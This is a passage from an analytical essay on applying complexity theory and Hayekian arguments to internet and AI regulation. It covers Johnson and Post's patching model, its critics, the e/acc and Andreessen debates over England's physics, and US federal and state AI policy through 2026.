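The case of shared gain also begins with A gaining 1 and B losing 3. But when B responds, both states rise to 6 and the total reaches 12. The national authority would have refused A's change here too, leaving the total at 8. This is the case where patching does better than a single decision-maker, but A's first move is the same as in the case of exported harm.

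The national authority misses the shared gain only because it changes one rule at a time. A legislature that knew the payoffs could change both rules at once and reach 12 immediately. The case for patching therefore depends on not knowing the payoffs. Patching can lead by chance to good combinations that nobody has identified beforehand, at the risk of leading to bad ones.

### How much should cross the border?

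Johnson and Post start from two requirements for good government. People who have to obey a rule should have a say in it, and so should people who feel its effects. Territorial government meets both requirements fairly well when the effects of people's actions fade with distance, because the two groups are then largely the same. On the internet, the two groups often differ. Suppose a web page in France shows the work of American authors in a way that French copyright law allows and American law forbids. If French law applies, the authors have no say in a rule that affects them. If American law applies, the French publishers have to obey a rule they had no say in.

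To test how much this matters, Johnson and Post built their own version of Kauffman's model and varied the overlap between the parts that determine a move and the parts it affects. The system performed best with an overlap of about 80 to 90 percent. It performed badly with little overlap. Complete overlap also reduced performance, because no patch could then push the whole system off a foothill.

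Johnson and Post overstate their case when they call their results and Kauffman's strong evidence for dividing polities into smaller units. The range of 80 to 90 percent applies only to one matrix size and one set of links, as they acknowledge. The payoffs in Kauffman's model are also random, so a patch harms its neighbours by accident, whereas a government can harm its neighbours deliberately by attracting an industry that keeps its profits at home while its pollution drifts abroad. Johnson and Post make this point themselves when they explain why governments tend to adopt too many rules that burden outsiders.

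They then compare ways of restoring the overlap online. A single set of global rules would take every effect into account but end local experiments. Governments could filter what crosses their borders, as Singapore did by giving its citizens access only to approved copies of web pages, but this would lose much of the internet's value. They could also apply their own laws to foreigners, as Minnesota tried to do with gambling on a foreign website, but those foreigners have no vote where the laws are made.

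Johnson and Post prefer to treat each online space as a separate jurisdiction. Its operator sets the rules, and users who dislike them leave. Some spaces would ban spam, for example, and others would tolerate it. A few might become havens for spammers, and everyone else could filter out these havens more easily than spammers scattered across the network.

Their simulation doesn't support this last step, because the proposal relies on users being able to move between online spaces, and the light bulbs can't move between patches. The proposal also assumes that most effects of an online space fall on the people who take part in it. Johnson and Post say exceptions are rare but don't measure how often they occur. They discuss someone harmed by false statements in a forum they have never visited, and suggest that the operator of the victim's own space could retaliate, or that operators might eventually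 agree on a right of reply.

They also wonder whether people want to be "treated as if we were light bulbs", since the average score can be high even when a few individuals are sacrificed. They answer that people are free to leave and found their own spaces. That freedom protects a forum's members, but it doesn't help someone who is defamed in a forum they never joined.

### Replies from other lawyers

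The article first appeared in Chicago-Kent Law Review's *Symposium on the Internet and Legal Theory* (1998), which Post co-edited and which includes several replies. In *Regulation of the Internet*, the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith (1998) identifies three fallacies in writing about the internet, one in each of three articles, and accuses Post and Johnson of assuming that cyberspace is sealed off from the real world. This is not quite fair, because Johnson and Post expect, and even want, online activity to have some effects outside cyberspace. But their proposal does require those effects to be small, and Goldsmith was right that online fraud or defamation injures people who live under ordinary governments. In a separate article, *Against Cyberanarchy*, Goldsmith (1998) adds that sceptics exaggerate how much online dealings differ from other dealings across borders, and underestimate the existing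 legal tools for handling them.

Radin and Wagner (1998), in *The Myth of Private Ordering*, object that private rules depend on public ones. A contract means little unless a court will enforce it, and courts also decide when fraud or duress voids it. If a community relies on custom alone, a member it expels unfairly has nowhere to appeal. Johnson and Post partly concede the point, since they want governments to use contract law to protect the boundaries of online spaces.

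Radin and Wagner's best example is the internet's domain name system. The engineers who set it up in the 1980s gave names to whoever asked first. This worked because anyone who missed one name could get another just as good. Then businesses came online, and many wanted the same names. Registered names rose from 156,961 in October 1995 to more than two million by early 1998. Speculators registered famous trademarks and offered to sell them to their owners. Compaq reportedly paid $3 million for altavista.com. By then, Radin and Wagner argue, the system seemed to need clear property rights and a way to enforce them. They conclude that lawyers should discuss good mixtures of law and custom instead of choosing between "top-down" and "bottom-up".

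Froomkin (1998), in *The Empire Strikes Back*, pointed out that jurisdictions without territory have existed before. In the Ottoman Empire, for example, treaties allowed foreign consuls to try cases between their own citizens. But he doubted that modern states would recognize cyberspace as a jurisdiction. He expected them to make international agreements instead and feared that established industries would shape the agreements for their own benefit.

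The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued that software constrains what people can do online much as law does, so its design is a political matter and should not be left to engineers alone. His best-known statement of this argument is *Code* (1999), and Maher's *Complexity and Code* summarizes his earlier work. The argument weakens Johnson and Post's description of electronic boundaries as "natural", because somebody decides whether a service requires a login, reveals a user's location or lets messages through from outside. How much harm crosses a boundary therefore depends partly on design, which a government can influence.

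Maher himself saw complexity as a reason for caution. Law, markets, social norms and software all affect one another, so a rule written into software may have unintended consequences. He addressed this warning to governments, but it applies equally to a company that changes the rules of a large platform.

### What governments did next

*Who Controls the Internet?* (2006), by Goldsmith and Tim Wu, another legal scholar, describes nine cases in which governments regulated online life after all. Kerr reviews these cases in *Enforcing Law Online* (2007). In 2000 a French judge ordered Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi goods, and Yahoo, which had assets in France that a court could seize, took the auctions down. China blocked foreign sites and censored domestic ones. A company on an abandoned tower in the North Sea offered to host data beyond the reach of governments, but failed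 partly because other companies would not cooperate with its customers.

Johnson and Post expected filtering by location to be "costly in the extreme and quite possibly futile". By the mid-2000s, commercial services could identify a user's country with up to 99 percent accuracy. Determined users could evade them, but most people don't try.

The cases also support Radin and Wagner. The auction site eBay began by relying on trust and settling disputes informally. As it grew, it relied on binding contracts and a security staff of 800 who worked closely with the police, and it stayed out of Russia because contracts there were unreliable. Even the network's address system had a centre. In 1998 the engineer Jon Postel, who had long managed it under a government contract, asked the operators of eight of the twelve regional servers to treat his computer as the authority, and all eight agreed. Ira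 Magaziner, who had supervised the White House's 1997 Framework, which praised bottom-up governance, threatened to sue unless Postel reversed the change.

Kerr thinks nine stories are enough to refute the claim that no law can work online, but they can't show how often laws do work there. He suggests that a law's success depends on whom it regulates, what enforcement costs, how much compliance it needs and which side is ahead technically.

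They also don't resolve Johnson and Post's complaint about legitimacy. Yahoo had said it could not remove the auctions for French users alone, so a French court ended up deciding what Americans could buy. In another of the cases, an Australian court applied Australia's broad libel law to an article on an American newspaper's website because someone in Australia had read it. Governments could enforce their laws on the internet, but doing so sometimes bound people who had no say in those laws.

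### Patching as a case for regulation

The same theory can support keeping more regulators. Cherry (2007), in *The Telecommunications Economy and Regulation as Coevolving Complex Adaptive Systems*, applies it to American telephone and internet policy, where federal and state authorities share responsibility. Like the opponents of regulation, she starts from the idea that regulators are less and less able to bring about the specific outcomes they want. She infers that policy must be able to adapt, and that federalism helps because it is a form of patching. States try different rules and, because they are linked to each other and to the federal government, can learn from the results while the system as a whole stays stable.

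Cherry therefore urges great caution about complete preemption, where federal law overrides all state law on a subject, and even more about full deregulation. Either policy would remove the diversity that lets the system adapt.

The figures from Campbell and colleagues support her more on deregulation than on preemption. If a federal regulator replaces the states, the system becomes one large patch. In the simulation, that made the result only slightly worse, and no worse when there were few links. But if federal law overrides the states without replacing their rules, individual companies make the decisions, each in its own interest. The nearest equivalent in the simulation is a patch of one part, which gave by far the worst result at every value of K.

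The comparison is rough, since the model has no prices or lawsuits to make a company account for the harm it does to others. The model also leaves out the main practical argument for preemption, the expense of complying with fifty different laws, because its parts face no penalty when their neighbours follow different rules.

### Which AI harms stay within a state?

Opponents of state AI laws can use Post and Johnson's reasoning to argue that when a developer sells one product everywhere, a large state can in effect set the rules for people who never voted for its legislators. Supporters can reply, using Cherry's reasoning, that preemption would end experiments from which other states and Congress could learn. Which side is right depends on where a particular use of AI has its effects.

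Suppose a state agency uses software to decide who receives welfare benefits. The state's residents suffer from any mistakes, its taxpayers gain from any savings, and the same voters can hold the legislature responsible for both. Other states can compare results and copy what works. Much the same applies to AI in schools and local policing, and the theory gives little reason for preemption in all these cases.

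Software that screens job applicants is a mixed case. The applicants mostly live in the state, but the developer may be elsewhere and sell a single version nationwide. How much of the burden falls outside the state depends on how the law is written. Most of it stays inside if the law requires employers to tell applicants about the software and check its decisions for discrimination, but customers in other states share the cost if the developer has to rebuild the product. Developers can reduce this effect by offering different versions in different states, though this is easier for some products than others.

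Frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, are the hardest case for state law. If someone uses one to attack computer networks or help make a biological weapon, the victims could be anywhere. The state where the developer is based receives the jobs and tax revenue, but nearly all the potential victims live elsewhere, so it has a reason to regulate too little, as in the example of exported harm. A state without AI developers may be tempted to regulate too much, since its residents would be protected while others bore much of the cost. For these models, the theory supports rule-making by an authority accountable to everyone affected.

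States are also less likely to learn from each other about such dangers. In the NK model, each move's effect on its patch is known immediately and exactly. A state that requires checks on hiring software could see results within a few years. But if a disaster is rare, a state with weak rules and a state with strong ones may both go for years without one, and neither will find out which rules were better. Patching also relies on the system recovering from bad moves, and recovery might not be possible after some harms from AI.

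The argument for a national authority over frontier models supports federal rules, but not overriding state laws without replacing them, because then no government would weigh the harm to people in other states. A federal minimum that let states go further would stop them from competing to attract developers with weaker rules, but a strict state could still burden the rest of the country. A federal maximum would solve that problem but would freeze the rules at whatever level Congress chose.

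States could also experiment first, with national rules adopted later. Campbell and colleagues tried something similar on a simulated lattice of sixteen parts. They improved small patches separately, merged them into larger ones, and finally improved the lattice as a whole. In each of the first five landscapes they list, this did 5 to 14 percent better than treating the lattice as a single patch from the start, whereas keeping it permanently divided did worse. A simulation of sixteen parts is weak evidence about fifty states. The sequence would also suit hiring software better than frontier models, because waiting for states to experiment with frontier models means accepting the exported risk in the meantime.

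## Who brought the argument to AI, and in what forms?

Mark Miller, a computer scientist, and Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, brought Hayek's case against central planning to computer science in 1988 with three papers about programs that trade with one another. Over the next 35 years, other writers extended the case from programs to the whole AI industry. Some added that nobody can stop the process and that whatever it produces is good, two ideas that are not in Hayek's essay on knowledge.

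### Markets inside the computer

An operating system that allocates processor time by fixed rules has no way to identify which job matters most at a given moment, because that knowledge is scattered among thousands of programmers. In *Markets and Computation*, one of the three papers, Miller and Drexler concluded that computers were becoming "too complex for central planning" and proposed a market instead. A machine's owner charges programs for using it. Each program passes its costs on to the program or person it serves, and may add a royalty. A program only has to earn more than it spends, because the price of processor time already reflects demand from other programs.

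Miller and Drexler hoped that this market would also speed up work on AI. People would build what they know into programs that sell services, and the programs together could solve problems that none could solve alone. They argued that human society already works this way and achieves things that would take a supergenius, even though it has no goals of its own.

Miller and Drexler distinguished software from society. Inside a computer, designers can make it impossible for one program to tamper with another, whereas a legal system can only punish people who break its rules. Programs also need not pollute or otherwise harm those that never agreed to deal with them. Much regulation exists because human markets lack these two features. Miller and Drexler also did not want to decentralize everything. The economist Ronald Coase had argued that firms exist because bargaining in markets is expensive,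 so they expected "islands of central direction in a sea of trade".

### The Extropians and the debate over growth

The Extropians, who hoped to overcome ageing and other human limits through technology, formed around a magazine that the philosopher Max More and the lawyer Tom Bell started in 1988. Spontaneous order was among their principles until More replaced it with "open society". Their mailing list included the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom and Yudkowsky later founded two of the first organizations to study the dangers of advanced AI, so a circle enthusiastic about undesigned order also produced some of the earliest warnings about it.

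In his 2007 essay "The Futility of Emergence", Yudkowsky argued that calling intelligence an emergent product of neurons adds nothing to calling it a product of neurons. He suggested replacing "emergent" with "magical" and checking whether the sentence explains any less. He did not object to the word when the writer also describes the mechanism. Hayek's account of the tin market meets that standard, but John Perry Barlow's prediction that good governance would emerge in cyberspace does not.

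In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether growth from advanced AI would be spread across the economy or concentrated in one project. Hanson noted that world output had doubled roughly every thousand years under farming and about every fifteen years under industry, and he thought AI might shorten the doubling time to weeks. But he expected many firms to share in the growth, because most innovations are small and firms buy, copy and leak them. Yudkowsky replied that a human brain is not very different from a chimpanzee's and yet achieves vastly more, so a few deep insights might matter more than many small ones. He also argued that an AI that improved its own design would become better at making the next improvement, so one project could pull far ahead of all others, perhaps within days.

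The disagreement matters for regulation because a market can discipline a company only while the company has competitors and customers who can refuse to buy. In Hanson's scenario they remain, although they would have to react very fast, while in Yudkowsky's they soon cease to matter. Several companies have stayed close together at the frontier, as Hanson would have expected. This is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky than it is for Hanson, because Yudkowsky's prediction was about systems that do most of the work of improving themselves.

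### The current advocates

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, brought the argument into Washington think tanks with his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), and he and two colleagues applied it to AI in 2017. He argues that governments should allow new technologies by default and deal with problems as they arise, mostly through existing law, the courts and industry standards. He draws on Hayek and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that societies become safer by trial and error than by trying to foresee every danger. Thierer makes an exception for harms that are highly probable, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic. Much of his disagreement with AI safety researchers is therefore about whether AI poses such harms.

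Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is more ambitious. The Twitter account Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The account belonged to Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google and later co-founded the computing company Extropic. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes him describing e/acc's task as building a conduit for "the thermodynamic god that created us".

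Verdon and a second pseudonymous writer, bayeslord, argue in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022) that matter tends to arrange itself to capture more energy and turn it into entropy (roughly, disorder). They describe life as one result of this tendency and intelligence as a faster version of it. In their view, companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that directs resources to the useful ones. They conclude that people should help the process along.

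They credit the idea of capitalism as intelligence to Nick Land, a British philosopher who wrote about cybernetics in the 1990s. Wiener had treated runaway positive feedback mainly as a fault in a control system. Land saw it as the essence of capitalism, in which technology and commerce keep speeding each other up. He did not expect humans to remain in charge or even to survive unchanged.

Andreessen took the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land for his 2023 manifesto, but he says the machine "works for us". His list of "patron saints" includes Land, Hayek and the two people who wrote the e/acc notes. It also includes Kevin Kelly, Stewart Brand and Louis Rossetto, from the circle around *Wired*, and George Gilder, who co-wrote the Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age.

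Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered Andreessen a month later with "My techno-optimism". He called his alternative d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defence, decentralization or democracy. Buterin shares Andreessen's distrust of central power, but he doesn't think decentralized societies are safe in all conditions. He argues that they do well where defence is easier than attack, as it was in the mountains of Switzerland. He therefore wants people to speed up vaccines, air filtering, secure software and other protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. In 2025 he suggested that governments might need the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 percent or more for a year or two if AI became an emergency.

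### Four claims

These writers combine four separate claims. They argue that regulators cannot know enough to steer a complex system (the knowledge claim), that decentralized systems correct their own errors (self-correction), that nobody can stop the process (inevitability), and that what evolves is good (evolution).

| Author | Knowledge | Self-correction | Inevitability | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
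| Thierer | Needs it | Needs it in part, with courts as a backstop | Does not need it | Does not need it |
| Verdon and bayeslord | Need a very strong version | Need it | Invoke it | Need it |
| Andreessen | Needs it | Needs it | Does not need it | Needs a weak version: buyers select what serves them |
| Buterin | Accepts much of it | Accepts it where defence has the advantage | Rejects it | Rejects it |

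Since the knowledge claim justifies inaction only if the system corrects its own mistakes, Thierer and Andreessen depend heavily on self-correction.

Verdon and bayeslord go beyond Hayek's point about scattered facts. They argue in the e/acc notes that control would fail even if a government could observe everything, because society is chaotic and any model that people can understand is too simple for it. But if no such model can predict where civilization is going, they also cannot know that it is going somewhere good, so their optimism has to rest on the evolution claim.

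### Can nobody stop it?

Verdon and bayeslord want people to follow the "will of the universe", but they also complain that over-regulation slows progress. If governments can slow progress, they can choose its speed, which is most of what Verdon and bayeslord are arguing about. In *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter complains that when supporters are told a natural tendency isn't good just because it is natural, they switch to arguing that it is pointless to fight the universe. That argument gives nobody a reason to accelerate. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point by noting that someone thrown out of an aeroplane does not get to choose whether to obey gravity.

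Andreessen's own account of nuclear power is a counterexample to inevitability. President Nixon called in 1973 for 1,000 nuclear power plants by 2000, and Andreessen blames the precautionary principle for the failure to build them. Historians also point to rising costs, but if Andreessen is right, opponents held back a major technology for half a century. He also quotes the physicist David Deutsch's view that the future is "open, not predetermined". His manifesto is a call to action, which makes more sense if the outcome is not inevitable.

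A more plausible version of the claim is based on rivalry between countries rather than physics. If one country restrains its AI companies, another may go ahead. Nuclear power gives this some support, since France built most of its reactors while American orders dwindled. But the strength of the rivalry depends on how many countries can build the technology, how much they would lose by holding back and whether they can check on each other. Chip factories, for example, are harder to hide than software. Rivalry can therefore be a reason to seek an agreement between governments, and even a unilateral delay can be useful if the leading country uses the time to develop safeguards.

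### What England's physics establishes

Verdon and bayeslord base the evolution claim on the work of Jeremy England, a physicist who studies matter that an outside force keeps supplying with energy, such as molecules in sunlight. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, asked which of two end states, B or C, such a system is more likely to reach from a starting state A in a given time. In simplified notation, their answer is

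ln [P(A→B) / P(A→C)] = Δ ln Ω + Δ ln R + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

Each Δ is the value for B minus the value for C. Ω measures how many microscopic arrangements count as that end state. R is the probability that the system would return to A if the process ran in reverse, and it reflects the height of the barriers along the way. Ψ is the average heat released along the way, divided by the temperature, and Φ corrects for how much that heat varies. If the other terms are equal, the system more often ends up in states it reaches by reliably absorbing energy and releasing it as heat. England calls this dissipative adaptation.

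A simple example, which involves no reproduction or competition, is a particle between two barriers that start at the same height. An outside force makes the left barrier rise and fall quickly, along with the energy of the state behind it. The particle mostly crosses to the left when that barrier is low. The state behind it is then low too, so the particle drops into it and releases heat. If the barriers are ten times the thermal energy, a jump to the left is about 27 times as likely as a jump to the right, averaged over a cycle, according to the formula of Perunov and colleagues.

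The mathematics appears sound. The 2019 review *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* accepts that systems are more likely to follow paths that release more heat, and the LessWrong essay, though hostile to e/acc, finds no error in the derivation. But England called the process a "hypothesized mechanism" in *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly* (2015), and Marsh described its link to actual physical systems as "still somewhat controversial" in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022).

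Verdon and bayeslord write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy. The exponential comes from an older equation that compares a process with its reversal. An egg is far more likely to break than a broken one is to reassemble itself, but we can't infer from this whether the egg will end up on the floor or in a pan. Marsh quotes an anonymous referee who objects that a path can be much likelier than its reverse without being likelier than a completely different path from the same starting point.

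When England's group does compare different paths, heat is only one of several terms. Perunov and colleagues state that releasing the most heat is not, by itself, a likely outcome, because the heat may vary too much. In a later simulation by Kachman, Owen and England, which Marsh describes, a toy chemical system ended in states that absorbed less energy than earlier states had. England conceded in 2015 that the likeliest result is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet". *What is nonequilibrium?* (2026), another review, stresses that effects other than heat release help determine which states a system ends up in.

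The theory also explains little about whole planets. The LessWrong essay points out that Earth turns sunlight into heat whether or not anything lives on it, and that lifeless Mercury receives roughly as much sunlight in total. One commenter fairly objects that life may still have the advantage in some smaller system, such as a patch of ocean. But to find out, a researcher would have to work out the barriers and reversal probabilities, which requires the chemistry that the general principle was supposed to make unnecessary. The theory doesn't cover the universe as a whole, because no known outside force supplies it with energy.

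### From physics to values

Even if England's theory were entirely correct, it would not imply how fast to develop AI, because his equation gives only the odds of different outcomes under given conditions. Nor does releasing more heat always make a living process work better. *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate* (2017) gives counterexamples. In the 2019 review's formula for things that copy themselves, releasing more heat raises the maximum growth rate, but durability and organization lower it, and people presumably want a civilization to have both.

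The equation also contains no value judgment. A forest fire turns stored energy into heat much faster than the living forest does, but nobody thinks this makes the fire better. In the LessWrong essay's extreme example, throwing matter into a large black hole creates far more entropy than letting life feed on it.

Verdon and bayeslord also use a result from population genetics, Fisher's fundamental theorem, to argue that society should keep as much variety as possible. In their version, average fitness rises in proportion to the variance in fitness. For example, if half the members of a population each leave one exact copy of themselves and the other half each leave three, average fitness is 2. Three quarters of the next generation then belong to the type that leaves three, so the average rises to 2.5. The gain of 0.5 equals the original variance (1) divided by the original average (2).

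"Fitness" here means only the number of copies, so the arithmetic is the same for life-saving drugs and phishing emails. Selection also reduces variety, and in the second generation of the example the variance has fallen to 0.75. A market that one winner takes over loses variety even without regulation, so the theorem gives someone who values variety a reason to support antitrust law as well as a reason to fear rigid rules.

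Verdon and bayeslord have no particular loyalty to biological life, so humans might not survive. They argue that unconscious intelligence would be at an evolutionary disadvantage, which would at least guarantee that the survivors are conscious. They offer no evidence for this, and England's equation has no term for consciousness.

Admirers of Hayek have also warned against inferring merit from success. *Hayek's Tragic Capitalism*, in the Claremont Review of Books, explains that Hayek saw no necessary connection between market outcomes and virtue. The lawyer Timothy Sandefur, in Cato Unbound's *The Light “Between the Lines” Is Doing All the Work* (2009), praises Hayek's essay on knowledge but criticizes his attempts to draw moral conclusions from spontaneous order.

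### Is Andreessen a Hayekian?

In *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2023) argues that Andreessen's manifesto repeats the "religion of the engineers" that Hayek spent years attacking, with markets in place of the state. Hayek used the phrase to mock the followers of Henri de Saint-Simon, a French utopian who wanted a scientific elite to direct society. Farrell argues that Andreessen uses a grand vision of the future to dismiss present disagreements and treats opponents as enemies of progress. He draws on *Power and Progress*, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that workers share in the gains from technology only if they have enough power to demand it. On this view, whether companies use AI to help employees or to watch them is a political choice.

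Farrell admits that Hayek gives founders some support, since Hayek thought rich individuals play an important part in progress. His comparison with the Saint-Simonians is also weak in one respect, because Hayek objected to them chiefly for wanting to plan society from above, while Andreessen wants nobody to plan it. Farrell is more persuasive about the manifesto's certainty. A venture capitalist who declares that any slowing of AI will cost lives is making the kind of confident forecast about a complex system that Hayek distrusted.

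Crooked Timber's *Accelerationism is Terrorism* (2023) objects that large hierarchical companies organize much of economic life, whereas Andreessen puts all real information "on the edges", with the people closest to the buyer. Miller and Drexler had allowed for such companies when they borrowed from Coase. The objection matters for AI because a few large companies decide internally what to train and when to release it, and prices constrain those decisions only indirectly.

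The best defence of Andreessen rests on his more modest passages, without the physics and the talk of infinity. He denies being a utopian and says he accepts people as they are, favours "testing ideas empirically" and expects change at the margin. On this view, markets work because they do not require anyone to be wise or kind. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 percent of its value, so delay mostly hurts other people. Those people are easy to overlook, because a patient who dies because nobody developed a drug does not appear in any accident report. The New Atlantis calls accelerationism an "overdue corrective" to years of gloom, and even a reader who agreed with Farrell commented that Andreessen was reacting to a habit of assuming the worst about every new technology.

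This defence justifies a presumption in favour of new technology and means regulators must count what people lose when technology is delayed, but it doesn't justify Andreessen's listing "risk management" and "trust and safety" among the enemy's ideas. Nordhaus estimated an average for past innovations, which cannot show that a particular AI system is safe. Someone who believes in testing ideas empirically has little reason to object when a government asks a company to test a powerful model before releasing it.

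## How far has the argument shaped US policy on AI?

Opponents of new AI rules have won most disputes over federal policy since January 2025, but not necessarily because the argument from complexity persuaded anyone. Officials who favour light-touch oversight usually give other reasons, above all competition with China and the cost of complying with many different state laws. Complexity has entered the debate mainly through the example of the 1990s internet and Adam Thierer's proposal for a pause in rule-making.

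### From the Biden order to the moratorium vote

In September 2023 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, submitted a statement to a hearing on transparency in AI. He warned that fear could trigger a "new regulatory superstructure" and make the country less competitive against China, according to the committee's *Sen. Cruz: AI Has Opportunity to Improve Lives*. He also credited the success of American internet companies to a bipartisan decision in the 1990s to avoid heavy intervention in the internet, according to Vote Smart's *Sen. Cruz*. Republicans held neither the White House nor the Senate in 2023, so Cruz was not defending something his party had already done.

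President Biden set some rules in advance with Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, which required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025 and replaced it with an order on "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", as the law firm Pillsbury recounts in *New Executive Order National Policy Framework Artificial Intelligence*. The new order's stated purpose was to sustain and enhance America's "global AI dominance". A month later Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that restricting AI would unfairly benefit established companies and paralyze a promising technology. These economic and strategic reasons would apply equally to a technology whose behaviour was easy to predict.

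Thierer (2025) appealed to complexity in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, a submission to a House working group. He wrote that AI policy is complicated "precisely because AI technology itself is so multi-dimensional and rapidly changing". He asked Congress to override state AI laws or, failing that, to pass a "learning period moratorium", a temporary ban on certain new AI rules at the federal, state and local levels. Existing laws on deceptive business practices, civil rights and product recalls would still apply.

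Most of Thierer's submission is about things other than complexity and emergence. Lawmakers across the country had introduced more than 900 AI bills by the end of March 2025, compared with 743 in all of 2024, and Thierer argued that small companies could not afford to comply with the resulting laws. He cited Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, a Democrat who had signed a major AI law while warning that a patchwork of such laws would deter competition. Thierer also argued that overregulation would cause the United States to lose its lead over China.

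Such a "learning period" would also limit learning about regulation, because no state could try out new rules of the kind it covers.

In May 2025 the House approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Thierer had proposed the idea the year before and testified for it that week, according to *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*, a notice from the R Street Institute, the think tank where he works. But the House version left the federal government free to regulate AI.

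Cruz, by then chair of the Commerce Committee, promoted the moratorium in the Senate. At a hearing that month, he contrasted America's history of entrepreneurial freedom with Europe's "command and control policies" and urged Congress to learn from how it had treated the early internet, according to the transcript in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Video Sen Ted Cruz presiding over hearing with Sam Altman* (2025). Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told him it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation".

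On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from Trump's budget bill. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) describes unusually broad opposition, including parents who blamed online services for their children's deaths and most Republican governors. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, pointed out that Congress had failed to protect children and performers from AI while states had passed laws to do so.

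The vote margin overstates the opposition to the moratorium. Cruz and Blackburn had agreed on a five-year version with exemptions for child safety and performers' rights, and the deal collapsed only when Blackburn withdrew the night before the vote. Cruz himself then voted to remove the moratorium. Still, the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* attributes the collapse partly to discomfort with centralizing authority over AI. People who distrust central control could therefore support or oppose the moratorium, depending on whether they worried more about governments overriding companies or Washington overriding the states.

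### Executive orders, export controls and voluntary promises

According to Cruz in *Will AI's Future be American?*, the administration's AI Action Plan, published later in July 2025, called for removing outdated federal regulations and denying federal money to states with "unduly restrictive" AI rules. Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act to carry the plan further. The bill would let a company ask an agency to waive or modify a federal rule for two years, in return for managing the risks and reporting unexpected incidents. Congress would learn which rules agencies waived most often and could change them permanently.

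The SANDBOX Act fits the case for trial and error better than either of Trump's orders does, because it would produce evidence about which rules get in the way. That evidence would be one-sided, since companies would apply for relief from rules that are too strict but wouldn't ask for new rules where they are missing.

Republican leaders and the White House next tried to add a pause on state AI laws to the annual defence bill. When that failed, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025, as Roll Call's *With executive order Trump moves to undo state AI laws* (2025) reports. In the order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he objects that fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, that some states force developers to build "ideological bias" into models, and that some state laws regulate beyond state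 borders. He adds that the United States is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy".

A president cannot repeal state laws, so Trump told the Attorney General to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws, except on child safety and a few other subjects. David Sacks, his AI adviser, stressed the child safety exception at the signing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs executive order to combat state AI regulation*. After the July vote, that exception was probably the most useful concession to offer.

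In June 2026 the administration intervened in the AI industry, which it had promised to leave alone. The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next one. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) write in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that both restrictions ended within weeks after informal negotiations. AI companies had little warning of what the government would object to and no settled way to appeal. Constantin (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* that some executives told Politico this was more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed, and now wanted formal rules. The industry had donated heavily to Trump, expecting him to leave AI alone.

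Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, suggested a compromise that summer, an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Altman and Elon Musk praised the idea, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a mistake. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces federal securities law under the supervision of a government agency. An AI body without such a law or agency behind it would have much less power to make its members comply.

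By September several AI leaders were warning of catastrophic risks, and companies had disclosed new safety incidents. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, answered that the companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, called for "decisive congressional action immediately", according to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026).

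On 29 September Trump met technology executives at the White House. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a voluntary plan for internal controls and independent audits. Each company remains responsible for the safety of its own technology, though the signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the plan as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left some questions unanswered.

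The same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill without a recorded vote, a procedure that any one senator can stop. His bill would have created a safety board with power to set standards and required frontier developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Cruz objected, saying that the bill gave the board too much authority and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). But he said he shared the concerns about safety and was working with members of both parties on a bill about catastrophic risks.

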